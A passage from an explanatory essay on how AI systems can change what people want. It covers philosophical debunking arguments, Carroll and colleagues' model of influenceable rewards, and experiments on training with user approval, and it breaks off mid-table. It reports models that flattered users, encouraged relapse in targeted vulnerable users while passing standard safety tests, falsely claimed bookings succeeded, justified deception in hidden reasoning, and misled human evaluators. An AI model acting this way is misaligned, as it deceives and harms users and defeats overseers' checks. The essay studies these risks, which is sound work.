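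Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt* argues that this distinction won't persuade someone who is trying to work out what to believe. A detective has been up all night on a jewel theft with two suspects, and concludes from the evidence that Lucy is the thief. Her partner tells her that when she reasons late at night, she is always confident but does no better than chance. Many philosophers think she should return to 50% confidence that Lucy did it. A man tries to justify his belief that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will be like the past. He fails, but most of us think he should keep his belief. Both people set aside part of their thinking and can't reach their original belief without it. Why should only the detective give hers up?

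Vavova would say that the detective's record gives her a positive reason to think she is wrong, while the man has no such reason. But the detective has to decide whether to set aside her night's reasoning. If she uses that reasoning to decide, the fingerprints and letters still point to Lucy, so this seems to be one of the nights when she got it right, and going back to 50% would mean ignoring good evidence. If she doesn't use it, 50% seems right, but only because she has already set the reasoning aside. Doubting the sunrise likewise seems right to anyone who has already stopped relying on the past. The detective would have good reason to think she was wrong if she ignored the evidence about Lucy, but it doesn't follow that she should doubt her conclusion when she has that evidence. A neighbour who knows less than I do may also have good reason to think I am wrong, and that doesn't mean I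 should agree with him.

Schoenfield concludes that reasoning aimed at the truth can't settle whether to give in to a doubt of this kind, and that a person may do either. She suspects our habits of doubt have a practical origin. An engineer who programs a robot to explore Mars might have it distrust calculations made on a low battery, but wouldn't want it to abandon its beliefs about Earth just because it had never been there. Evolution may have made us similarly sensitive to the mistakes our ancestors tended to make. She allows that Vavova's principle might still be a truth about rationality.

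The argument is strong against telling the detective to drop her belief, but much weaker against telling her to check it. Even using all her evidence, she isn't certain that Lucy is guilty, and rereading the file after some sleep does far less harm than arresting the wrong woman. She should reread it whether or not she sets her night's reasoning aside. The nurse can distrust her wish to leave in this mild sense, by checking it before she resigns, without first deciding whether to give it up.

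### What can a preference be wrong about?

If a woman prefers tea to coffee because her mother always made tea, her preference can't turn out to be false. This matters because the worry about irrelevant influences depends on caring about the truth. In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) says that a person regards a belief as arbitrary if she thinks she was just as likely to form it whether or not it was true. In her example, one coin decides whether a wall is red or blue, and a second coin decides which colour it will seem to be. Most people who knew this would rather have no opinion about the wall's colour than believe their eyes.

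It is surprisingly hard to say why. Believing their eyes would give them a 50% chance of being right, and people are often happy to take a bet like that with money. Schoenfield attributes this reluctance to how we value accuracy. Someone who is 50% confident that the wall is red expects that level of confidence to be more accurate than any other, so she won't want to change it without evidence. Valuing accuracy this way makes sense because we act on our beliefs and don't know in advance which choices they will guide. But none of this gives the tea drinker a reason to worry. She might resent a company that had spent a year getting her to prefer its brand, but the tea would taste no worse.

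Most important preferences depend on beliefs more than a taste for tea does. The nurse wants to leave partly because she believes night shifts are damaging her health and other work would pay enough. She also expects to be happier as a counsellor, and thinks she could still help people who are ill. She could be wrong about any of this, so Vavova's and Schoenfield's questions about beliefs can be adapted to her case. We can ask whether the assistant would have been just as likely to make her want to leave if leaving were wrong for her.

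If it sympathised with every complaint, the answer may be close to yes, because it would have given the same sympathy to a nurse who had a bad week on a good ward. But nurses on bad wards have more to complain about, so even a flattering assistant will encourage them more often. An assistant that gave evidence about her health and pay would do much better, because the evidence would have changed if her situation had been different.

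White's explanation in terms of disagreement is less useful for preferences. A colleague's love of the ward is no evidence that the nurse is wrong to want to leave, because they are different people with different lives. The colleague's opinion matters more if she says the rota is about to improve, since that is a question of fact.

How much the nurse should worry also depends on how much she knows. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* distinguishes three kinds of case. A man who learns that a skilled hypnotist gave him a belief should normally drop it at once. A child who learns how litmus paper works because his father promised him an expensive toy has no reason to worry. In "gray cases", which fall between these two, a person has some reason to worry but not enough to give up the belief. For example, Silvia, a historian of medicine, finds documents showing that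 the Soviet Union contained an outbreak of plague in the 1930s. A friend points out that Silvia grew up in a communist household and may be too ready to believe them.

New information can turn a reason to check a conclusion into a reason to give it up. In another of Yarandi's examples, Jane has spent two months studying historical documents in a library when she hears that someone planted forgeries in one of the city's eight hundred libraries. This gives her a reason to phone her library, but not to give up her conclusions. When the librarian tells her that forgeries had replaced more than 90% of the library's historical documents before she started, she has to give up those conclusions.

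Yarandi thinks that in gray cases a person has a reason to investigate but no duty to. If Jane has lost interest in the subject, she does nothing wrong as a thinker by not phoning. The nurse's case is probably gray too, but she has a further reason to investigate, because she is about to give up a job she may not easily get back.

### How many people owe their preference to a push?

A rough calculation can show how likely it is that an influence changed what someone wants. In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 nurses would want to leave nursing if there were no AI system. An AI assistant pushes 300 of the nurses, chosen at random, towards leaving, and 60% of that group end up wanting to leave.

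Of the 300 nurses whom the assistant pushed, 180 want to leave. Sixty of them would have wanted to anyway, and the other 120 want to because of the push. Among the remaining 700 nurses, 140 want to leave. So the push accounts for 120 of the 320 nurses who want to leave, or 37.5%.

In general, let p0 be the share of people who would hold the preference unaided, p1 the share who hold it when pushed, and q the share whom the system pushes. If the push turns nobody away from the preference, the share of holders who owe it to the push is

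q(p1 − p0) / (q·p1 + (1 − q)·p0)

Here p0 is 0.2, p1 is 0.6 and q is 0.3, so the result is 0.12 / 0.32, or 37.5%. A nurse who knows only that she wants to leave should think there is a 37.5% chance that the assistant caused this wish. If she also knows that the assistant pushed her, the relevant group is the 180 nurses who were pushed and want to leave. The push caused the wish in 120 of them, so the chance rises to 67%.

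The result depends on which nurses are pushed. Unhappy nurses may be more likely to confide in an assistant, so more of the 300 might have wanted to leave anyway. If 40% would have, the figure for a nurse who knows she was pushed falls from 67% to 33%. The figure rises if the push puts some nurses off leaving, perhaps because they find the assistant irritating. If it put off 20 of the 60 who would otherwise have wanted to leave, and 180 still ended up wanting to, then only 40 of the 180 would have wanted to leave anyway. The other 140, or 78%, would owe their wish to the push.

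The share of nurses that the system pushes also matters. If it pushed 900 of the 1,000 nurses instead of 300, the figure for all nurses who want to leave would rise from 37.5% to 64%. The figure would also be harder to calculate, because researchers would have only the 100 other nurses to use in estimating how many would have wanted to leave without the push.

Even a very high figure wouldn't show that the preference is bad. Suppose leaving would be right for half of the 300 nurses and wrong for the rest, and the 60 who would have wanted to leave anyway are split evenly between the two groups. An assistant that flatters everyone might persuade 120 more nurses, 60 from each group. An assistant that gives accurate information about health and pay might also persuade 120, but 110 of them would be nurses for whom leaving is right. The formula gives 67% in both cases. That figure is the chance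 that the assistant made the difference for a nurse who wants to leave, but she also needs to know whether the assistant tended to persuade nurses for whom leaving is right.

A high figure also doesn't show that her old preference was better, since that one may have come from her mother's praise. If she questions the origin of one preference, she should question the origin of the other too. She could suspend judgement about a belief, but on Monday she will either go to work or not. Schoenfield quotes William James's remark that leaving a question open is itself a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

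### Evolution and culture shaped all our values

If an irrelevant origin is a reason to doubt a value, we may have reason to doubt every value we have. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes someone who learns that he was given a pill designed to make him believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, and one species is native to Australia, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers think that natural selection had a similar effect on our values. Sharon Street argues that it shaped them to a large extent, and that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so if our values match those truths, it is by luck.

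Culture and upbringing raise the same problem, so if the nurse must distrust her wish to leave because of where it came from, it seems she must also distrust her concern for ill people, her love for her family, and even her dislike of being manipulated. She would have no values left with which to judge anything, so the argument seems too broad.

An argument from origins need not apply to everything we believe or value. Dale and Saad point out that when accepting an argument would mean giving up a huge number of beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. But some evolutionary arguments are narrower. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not the case for concern for everyone, and François Jaquet argues that it undermines our tendency to favour our own species. These arguments are controversial, but if one of them succeeds,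 we still have other values to live by.

People are already wary of their craving for sugar without distrusting their love for their children. The craving probably evolved because sugar is high in calories, which was useful when food was scarce. Most people now have plenty to eat, so they have reason to doubt the craving because they know how it misleads them. The nurse is in a similar position if she learns that the assistant sympathised with whatever she said. It influenced one wish for one year, and she can judge that wish by values she had before she used the app.

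A second answer is that there may be no moral truths that our values could get wrong. Dale and Saad compare morality to etiquette. Nobody worries that our table manners came from an unreliable source, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. Street takes a similar view of morality. But if people's attitudes determine what is valuable, an AI system that changed everyone's attitudes would also change what is valuable, and nobody would have made a mistake.

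Street's own view is somewhat less permissive. She thinks moral facts are what would result from applying a certain procedure to people's attitudes, so an attitude can still be mistaken if it wouldn't survive that procedure. The nurse might find that her wish to leave conflicts with almost everything else she cares about. But this test only works if most of her other attitudes stay as they were. If the assistant had changed them all together, her wish might fit perfectly with the rest.

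Every value has some origin, but not all origins are equally good. The nurse's commitment to nursing has survived nine years of night shifts, bad managers and other people's questions, while she has discussed her wish to leave mostly with an assistant that agreed with her. That is a reason to test the new preference, though age alone doesn't make a preference reliable. People held some terrible values for centuries, often because their societies punished anyone who questioned those values.

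### Checking one's judgement with the same judgement

To look for an independent reason to doubt her wish, the nurse has to reason without the beliefs and habits the assistant may have influenced. This is easy if the assistant only told her that clinics pay as well as hospitals, because she can look up the pay scales. It is harder if she has also learned from a year of conversations to treat every bad shift as proof that she is in the wrong job, or to hear any objection as a lack of support, because she would bring those habits to the check.

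DiPaolo and Simpson give the example of Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. As a student he was interested in the feminist writer Margaret Fuller, until his seminary teachers chastised him for it. His radical aunt tells him that he only opposes women's suffrage because of how he was raised. If he then asks himself whether he has listened fairly to the other side, he will probably conclude that he has. His convictions lead him to think highly of people who agree with him and less of those who don't, and he believes he considered all this years ago.

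They conclude that telling people to review their beliefs carefully is usually redundant, because people think they already have. The advice is especially unhelpful if earlier manipulation has damaged a person's ability to do so. They suggest asking instead whether the belief came from indoctrination, meaning teaching designed to make people believe things they would otherwise reject. Ernest may never have considered why he stopped reading Fuller, so this question at least gives him something new to think about.

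In the worst case, a person has no independent beliefs left against which to check a preference. Vavova imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To judge the distinction independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, so her principle doesn't tell him to revise anything. That is a sensible reply to a sceptic, but it is uncomfortable when applied to manipulation, because the more of a person's outlook a system has changed, the less she has left that could give her an independent reason to doubt that outlook. Someone whose outlook had changed completely might not be irrational to trust it.

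The nurse is probably far from that point, and Yarandi's three ways of settling a gray case would all help her. The first is to find out more about the influence. She could read the chat log and count how often the assistant questioned what she said. She could also open a new account, describe the same ward as if she loved it, and see whether the assistant tells her to stay. If it agrees with her both times, its agreement is not evidence that she should leave.

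The second is to gather more evidence about the question itself. Yarandi describes Dan, whose abusive father believed that the sun goes round the earth. Dan became biased against his father's beliefs, but he later earned a doctorate in astronomy. He now has so much evidence that his original bad reason for disagreeing no longer matters. The nurse could spend a day with a school nurse, or take two weeks off, catch up on sleep and see whether she still wants to leave.

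The third is for the nurse to explain her reasons to someone the same factor hasn't influenced and see whether they are convinced. She could ask her sister, although her sister may have her own reasons for wanting her to stay where she is. Her sister's opinion would also be less useful if she had spent the year talking to the same assistant. As more people use the same few AI systems, it could become harder to find someone those systems haven't influenced.

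None of these checks is completely independent of the assistant, because it may have affected what the nurse thinks to look up and how she interprets what she finds. But the chat log, the day at the school, the two weeks off and her sister are very different sources of evidence. If all four support leaving, the assistant's influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

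## Why would an AI system change what people want?

The company behind the nurse's assistant wanted high ratings and didn't care whether she stayed in nursing. But some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so an assistant can earn higher ratings by changing what a person wants as well as by giving her what she already wants. If nurses who have decided to leave enjoy their evening conversations more than undecided nurses do, training on ratings will favour replies that help undecided nurses decide to leave.

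Developers usually train AI systems with a reward function, a formal score of how good each outcome is, which stands for what a person wants. Most training methods treat this function as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens when it can change and the system can affect it. (The lead author also led the 2023 paper on manipulation.)

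Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may score better than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant does that. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

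### A model in which preferences can change

Computer scientists often describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system takes an action at each of a series of steps and receives a score for it. Carroll and colleagues add a person whose state of mind can change along the way. Their model has five parts:

- s is the state of the world outside the person, such as whether Alice has a burger in front of her.
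- θ (theta) is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they rate what the system does, including their preferences, beliefs and moods.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and the person will be in states s′ and θ′ at the next step, given their present states and the action.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

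The system's actions can change θ, and two versions of the same person can give the same step different scores. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The horizon, H, is the number of steps whose scores the system tries to maximise.

θ can change even when a person's preferences, strictly speaking, do not. Someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten hasn't changed her tastes. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases as changes in reward function, but they doubt that current methods can separate preferences from everything else that affects people's choices. A method that infers what people want from their choices may wrongly infer that they like clickbait, or that a bad chess player is trying to lose.

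### Why it pays to make Bob a conspiracy theorist

Bob currently thinks little of conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him some, which makes him a believer by the next step, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original views. His score for each action depends on which version of him is judging it:

| Who is judging | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
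| Bob with his original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. This is "real-time reward":

the sum, from t = 0 to H − 1, of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

The first push scores −100 because the original Bob is judging it. Every later push scores +100 because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing scores 10 at each step. After two steps, the total is 0 for pushing each time and 20 for doing nothing. After three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing Bob scores higher from the third step on.

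The original Bob and the altered Bob disagree completely about whether the pushes were good. Over three steps, the original Bob would score the pushes at −300 and doing nothing at +30, while the altered Bob would score the pushes at +300 and doing nothing at −300. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

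Bob gets more satisfaction as a conspiracy theorist than he did before, but this defends the system only if it means he is better off. To conclude that, we have to assume that we can add up satisfaction over time and compare the scores of different versions of a person, and philosophers dispute both. We also have to assume that each version of Bob reports his scores honestly. If the original Bob knew how the system worked, he could score the first push at −10,000 to protect himself, and the altered Bob could reply with a bigger number of his own. Nothing in the model stops them from escalating forever.

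Changing what people want can also make them easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, explain that a recommender system predicts what its users will choose, and can do this better if their choices become more regular. They add that when a system keeps learning from its users, its developers may be unable to tell whether it has learned what users like or has taught them to like what it shows them.

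### Defining the baseline

To define the baseline, the course that Bob's preferences would have taken without the system, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step ("noop" is short for "no operation"). Under this policy the person's cognitive state still develops, as θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The "natural reward evolution" is the probability of each such sequence:

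P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

A policy influences the person if it gives these sequences different probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

These definitions don't mention intention, so they also cover side effects. A system scored only on how randomly it acted wouldn't need to change anyone to score well, but if its random behaviour changed people, it would still count as having an incentive for influence. The definitions also cover a system that keeps someone's preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed, such as the assistant that talked the nurse out of every doubt about nursing.

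The difficulty is deciding what counts as "doing nothing". An assistant can stay silent, but a video platform has to show its users something. In a recommender example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. Earlier, in 2022, Carroll and three others proposed treating a preference change as natural if it would have happened under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin think the idea behind that proposal is promising but the definition is poor. One problem with the definition is that a month of random videos would also influence people.

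### Long horizons make influence more profitable

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that includes Bob's case. Their Theorem 1 covers cases where a person has two possible reward functions, the system's actions have fully predictable effects, and a person who has changed can't change back. Suppose the system could earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them. Then, if its horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

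This is because the system takes a loss only once, when it changes someone, but gains at every step afterwards. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers if the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same. Even a tiny gain is enough. If the altered Bob scored each push at +11 instead of +100, a push would score only one point more than doing nothing, and influence would still give a higher total from the 112th step onwards.

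The theorem is about the best possible policies, which training may never find. It also assumes that the person stays around for long enough, but a user who dislikes the first attempt to influence them can delete the app. So the theorem is a reason to expect pressure towards influence in systems that plan far ahead, but it doesn't show how often real systems will influence people as a result.

### Short horizons don't remove the incentive

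If long horizons are the problem, developers could train the system with a short one. With a horizon of two steps, the system wouldn't change what Bob wants. Some kinds of influence also take many steps to carry out, and a system trained with a shorter horizon can't learn them.

Some influence raises a system's score immediately. Suppose a user trusts the recommendations on a news site. He responds more to clickbait than to ordinary news, but afterwards he feels cheated and stops trusting the site, so he responds less to its later recommendations. A system that optimises only for his next response will choose clickbait, while one that also counts his later responses will choose ordinary news. YouTube experimented with longer time horizons partly for this reason. Even a system with a long horizon might show clickbait at the last step, if nothing that happens afterwards counts towards its score.

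Lengthening a system's planning horizon to get rid of clickbait could reward other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops serving clickbait once it can plan further ahead, but learns that it can get users addicted. Shortening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence people. In another of their examples, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each time, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and leaving the person alone is better for all others. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and so would shortening it from 20 to 10.

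### Would a better objective help?

Real-time reward is only one way to decide which version of a person should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including two of their own, and find a problem with each.

| Objective | What it maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's score at each step, by their preferences at that step | It can pay to give them preferences that are easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
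| Final reward | The score of every step by the preferences they end up with | It ignores their earlier objections, so even a single push pays in Bob's case |
| Initial reward | The score of every step by the preferences they started with | It can lock those preferences in, or satisfy them at great cost to the later person |
| Natural shifts reward | The score of each step by the preferences they would have had at that step without the system | It gives up on helping them improve on that course, and can still reward harmful influence |
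| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | It forbids welcome influence, and often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only | It still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The score of every step by one set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still move the person away from those preferences |
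| ParetoUD | The scores of all possible versions of the person, using only policies that none of them rates below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Several methods already in use resemble objectives near the top of the table. Recommender systems that plan ahead usually count clicks or other engagement as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Developers of language models often ask people to compare finished answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They can therefore prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out something awkward. These matches are approximate and rely on several simplifying assumptions that Carroll and colleagues make.

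### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

A system scored on how well it satisfies a person's initial preferences can't raise its score by changing them, because they are already fixed, but it may do so by stopping the person from changing. Suppose developers learn what a man wants from a therapy chatbot while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot to satisfy those wants over many conversations. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would soon have begun to question them.

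Carroll and colleagues give an odder example from a cooking game, in which a robot helps a human player. The player at first cares about the score and likes serving soup, but players come to enjoy whatever they do, so one who puts an onion in a pot will start to like handling onions. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences therefore has a reason to block the way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. A robot that maximises real-time reward has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions, so the player can get more pleasure from handling onions than from serving, and the robot may block the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions.

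Asking people again from time to time doesn't necessarily undo lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers first ask him what he wants, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and when they ask again next year he will give the same answer.

Maximising someone's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he becomes a poet, hates it, and scores his life at −10 each step. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences will still motivate him to become a poet and then keep encouraging him forever. Maximising natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on wanting to be a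 poet.

The assistant may have been right to encourage Derek at first. He knew poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, and many people would think a friend who helped him get started had been kind. The case against the assistant is much stronger later, when he wants to stop and it keeps encouraging him for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

### Giving every version of a person a veto

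The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between versions of a person. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every version the person could become scores it at least as high as inaction. In symbols, EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π_noop; θ) for every θ, where EU is the total score that version θ would expect. ParetoUD picks a Pareto efficient policy from this group, meaning that no other policy in the group would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

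This rule protects Bob, because his original self would veto every push. It could also permit some influence, such as teaching a student who would welcome the lesson both before and after it. But a single unwilling version of a person is enough to block an influence, even a version that would exist only if someone manipulated the person first. If a year of flattery could make the nurse so hostile to nursing that she would resent hearing anything good about her ward, the rule would stop the assistant from telling her anything good about it now, even if no one ever flattered her.

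Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five examples. ParetoUD permits something other than inaction in only one of them, and what it permits there isn't very attractive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, so ParetoUD permits it. But Charlie now worries about dehydration and feels bad about missing his new target, and he scores his life at −5, down from −1 before the assistant stepped in.

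### Why the numbers alone can't settle it

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges, and she now scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to find it.

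Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on information missing from the model. If we knew that Diana had signed up for the nudges and that the videos had misled Bob, we could treat them differently. But the researchers doubt that developers could collect all the information that matters. They also consider training on a person's "true" reward function, which would already take all of this into account, but they question whether such a function exists and see no practical way to learn it from biased and inconsistent feedback.

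The model leaves out higher-order preferences. Its reward functions score steps, not the change from one reward function to another, so it can't directly represent that Diana would like to become someone who enjoys exercise. Ashton and Franklin think these preferences are essential. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that got him to like mushrooms would be helping him, and one that never showed him a mushroom recipe could trap him in a preference he doesn't want. We can judge this only by knowing his higher-order preference. But they point out that a system that had to respect higher-order preferences might aim to change those too. It could first persuade Bob that open-minded people welcome conspiracy theories, and then show him some with his full approval.

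*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes these results as a reason to stop looking for a neutral system. It argues that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should aim to govern it responsibly. That seems right, since people who use a system every day will change somewhat whatever its objective is. But somebody still has to decide which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues similarly think designers must choose between systems that do very little and systems that embody a contestable judgement about what is good for people. They take some comfort in knowing that people manage to help one another without a theory of how to do it.

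### What happens when developers train on user approval

Bob, Derek and Diana are invented examples, with numbers chosen because they seemed plausible. They show that an objective can reward influence, but not that real training would produce it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training language models on the approval of simulated users. Companies have good reasons to train on the approval of real users. Users rate answers for free, satisfied users come back, and the ratings help a company tailor its product to each user.

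The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked with simulated users, played by another language model, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what users had liked and less of what they hadn't, and repeated the whole process several times. The conversations were of four kinds, with about 128,000 different openings.

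In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. In the booking conversations, users wanted a ticket but the booking tool failed, and they reacted badly if the model admitted this. It learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the last set of conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

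Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who would. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and encourage them to relapse, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the targeted users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without this hint. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. It also didn't show up in standard tests for flattery and toxic language, where the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than before training.

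The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety training data, even at up to three quarters of the total, made little difference to the therapy model's behavior. It did raise the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. In the booking conversations, though, after filtering, the model no longer lied but still steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

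The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning where users couldn't see it. The model nearly always justified encouraging harmful behaviour as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to deceive users for the same supposed reason. Although this looks like planning to manipulate, Williams and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion about the model's intentions, because what a model writes before it answers may not reflect how it arrives at the answer.

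These results are good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to win approval by harmful means, but much weaker evidence that it will teach a model to change what people want. The therapy users already wanted drugs and the political users already had their opinions, so the model only had to go along with them. The undecided users come closest to Bob, because the model helped to bring about a choice and then benefited from their good mood afterwards. But the researchers set up the simulation so that people who took the harmful step enjoyed it, which they call unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, where the theory predicts more influence, and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result. They may be right, but the evidence so far comes almost entirely from conversations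 of one or two exchanges.

The other doubt is about the simulated users. Training on real people's approval in these situations would be expensive and ethically difficult, but Williams and colleagues describe related evidence from a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. In that study, training on feedback from real people led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Those evaluators should be harder to exploit than ordinary users, because a model usually knows nothing about its evaluator, whereas users tell it a good deal about themselves.

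*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem in a chatbot that was already in public use. It reports that users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a system that learned from those ratings would learn to flatter. Users also seldom rewarded clarifying questions, even if these led to better answers later, which favoured long replies. After an experiment with training the chatbot directly on these signals failed, the team stopped doing so and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies. These findings concern flattery and long replies rather than what users want from life, but they show that the bias in approval exists outside simulations and that a company can notice it and act.

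Another problem with training on usage is that people may use a product more while liking it less. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reported that people studied over time sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People were most attached to systems with moderate levels of relationship-seeking behavior, not the highest levels. These findings don't show that training on usage caused this pattern, but a company that measured success by time spent would have counted it as an improvement.

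Personalisation could make all of this worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on everyone's pooled preferences produces a model that suits an average user who doesn't exist, and that models should instead learn continuously from each person's ratings, edits and engagement. Gârbacea accepts that this risks manipulation and lock-in, but thinks limits on personalisation can manage those risks. Williams and colleagues are more worried. Their model learned to exploit 2% of users even though all users shared it, and they expect a separate model for each user to increase this risk. Someone who always rewards agreement could unintentionally train an assistant that behaves badly only towards them.

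### When somebody does want to change people

Advertisers, political campaigns and governments often want to change people's preferences in a particular direction, and they don't need any of this theory to do it. As Carroll and colleagues observe, they can reward a system for the result they want, such as more purchases. People also use this method for good causes, for example to improve students' results. It is much harder to build a system that doesn't change people as a side effect.

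*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compares a language model trained on popular comments with models trained to express a particular belief, as a propagandist might. The first model learned from the most-liked comments about climate change. Nobody chose a message for it, and it produced whatever resembled those comments. Its estimated engagement was 7.25, about three times the 2.20 for a model trained on randomly chosen comments. Of the models trained to express a belief, the one that denied climate change had an estimated engagement of 1.91, and the one that affirmed it had 3.23. Both were less than half as engaging as the model trained on popular comments, so someone with a message to spread may have to give up some of the audience. These figures estimate engagement and don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

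Deliberate and unintended influence can be hard to separate in practice. A company may know that its product changes people and carry on because the changes are profitable, without caring how people change. Outsiders can also exploit a system that learns from approval by giving a thumbs up to the behaviour they want it to learn.

The direction of the influence is some evidence of its cause. If a recruitment agency were paying for the nurse's assistant to promote other careers, the assistant would probably steer happy and unhappy nurses alike towards leaving. An assistant that had only learned to please would be more likely to tell the happy ones to stay. So if the assistant still suggested leaving when the nurse praised the ward from a new account, she would have some reason to suspect a sponsor. But she couldn't be sure, because an assistant trained only on ratings might do the same if the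 highest ratings came from nurses who had decided to leave.

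## How far do AI systems move people's views and choices?

Training can reward an AI system for changing what people want, but that doesn't tell us how much current systems change people. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to hear an AI system's arguments or to do something else, and then compare the two groups' answers. The comparison group provides the baseline that the nurse can't observe. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that one of its teams has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years. But most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions about public policy, not what people want for their own lives.

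### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive leading AI systems and human persuaders were in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

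The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI systems' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
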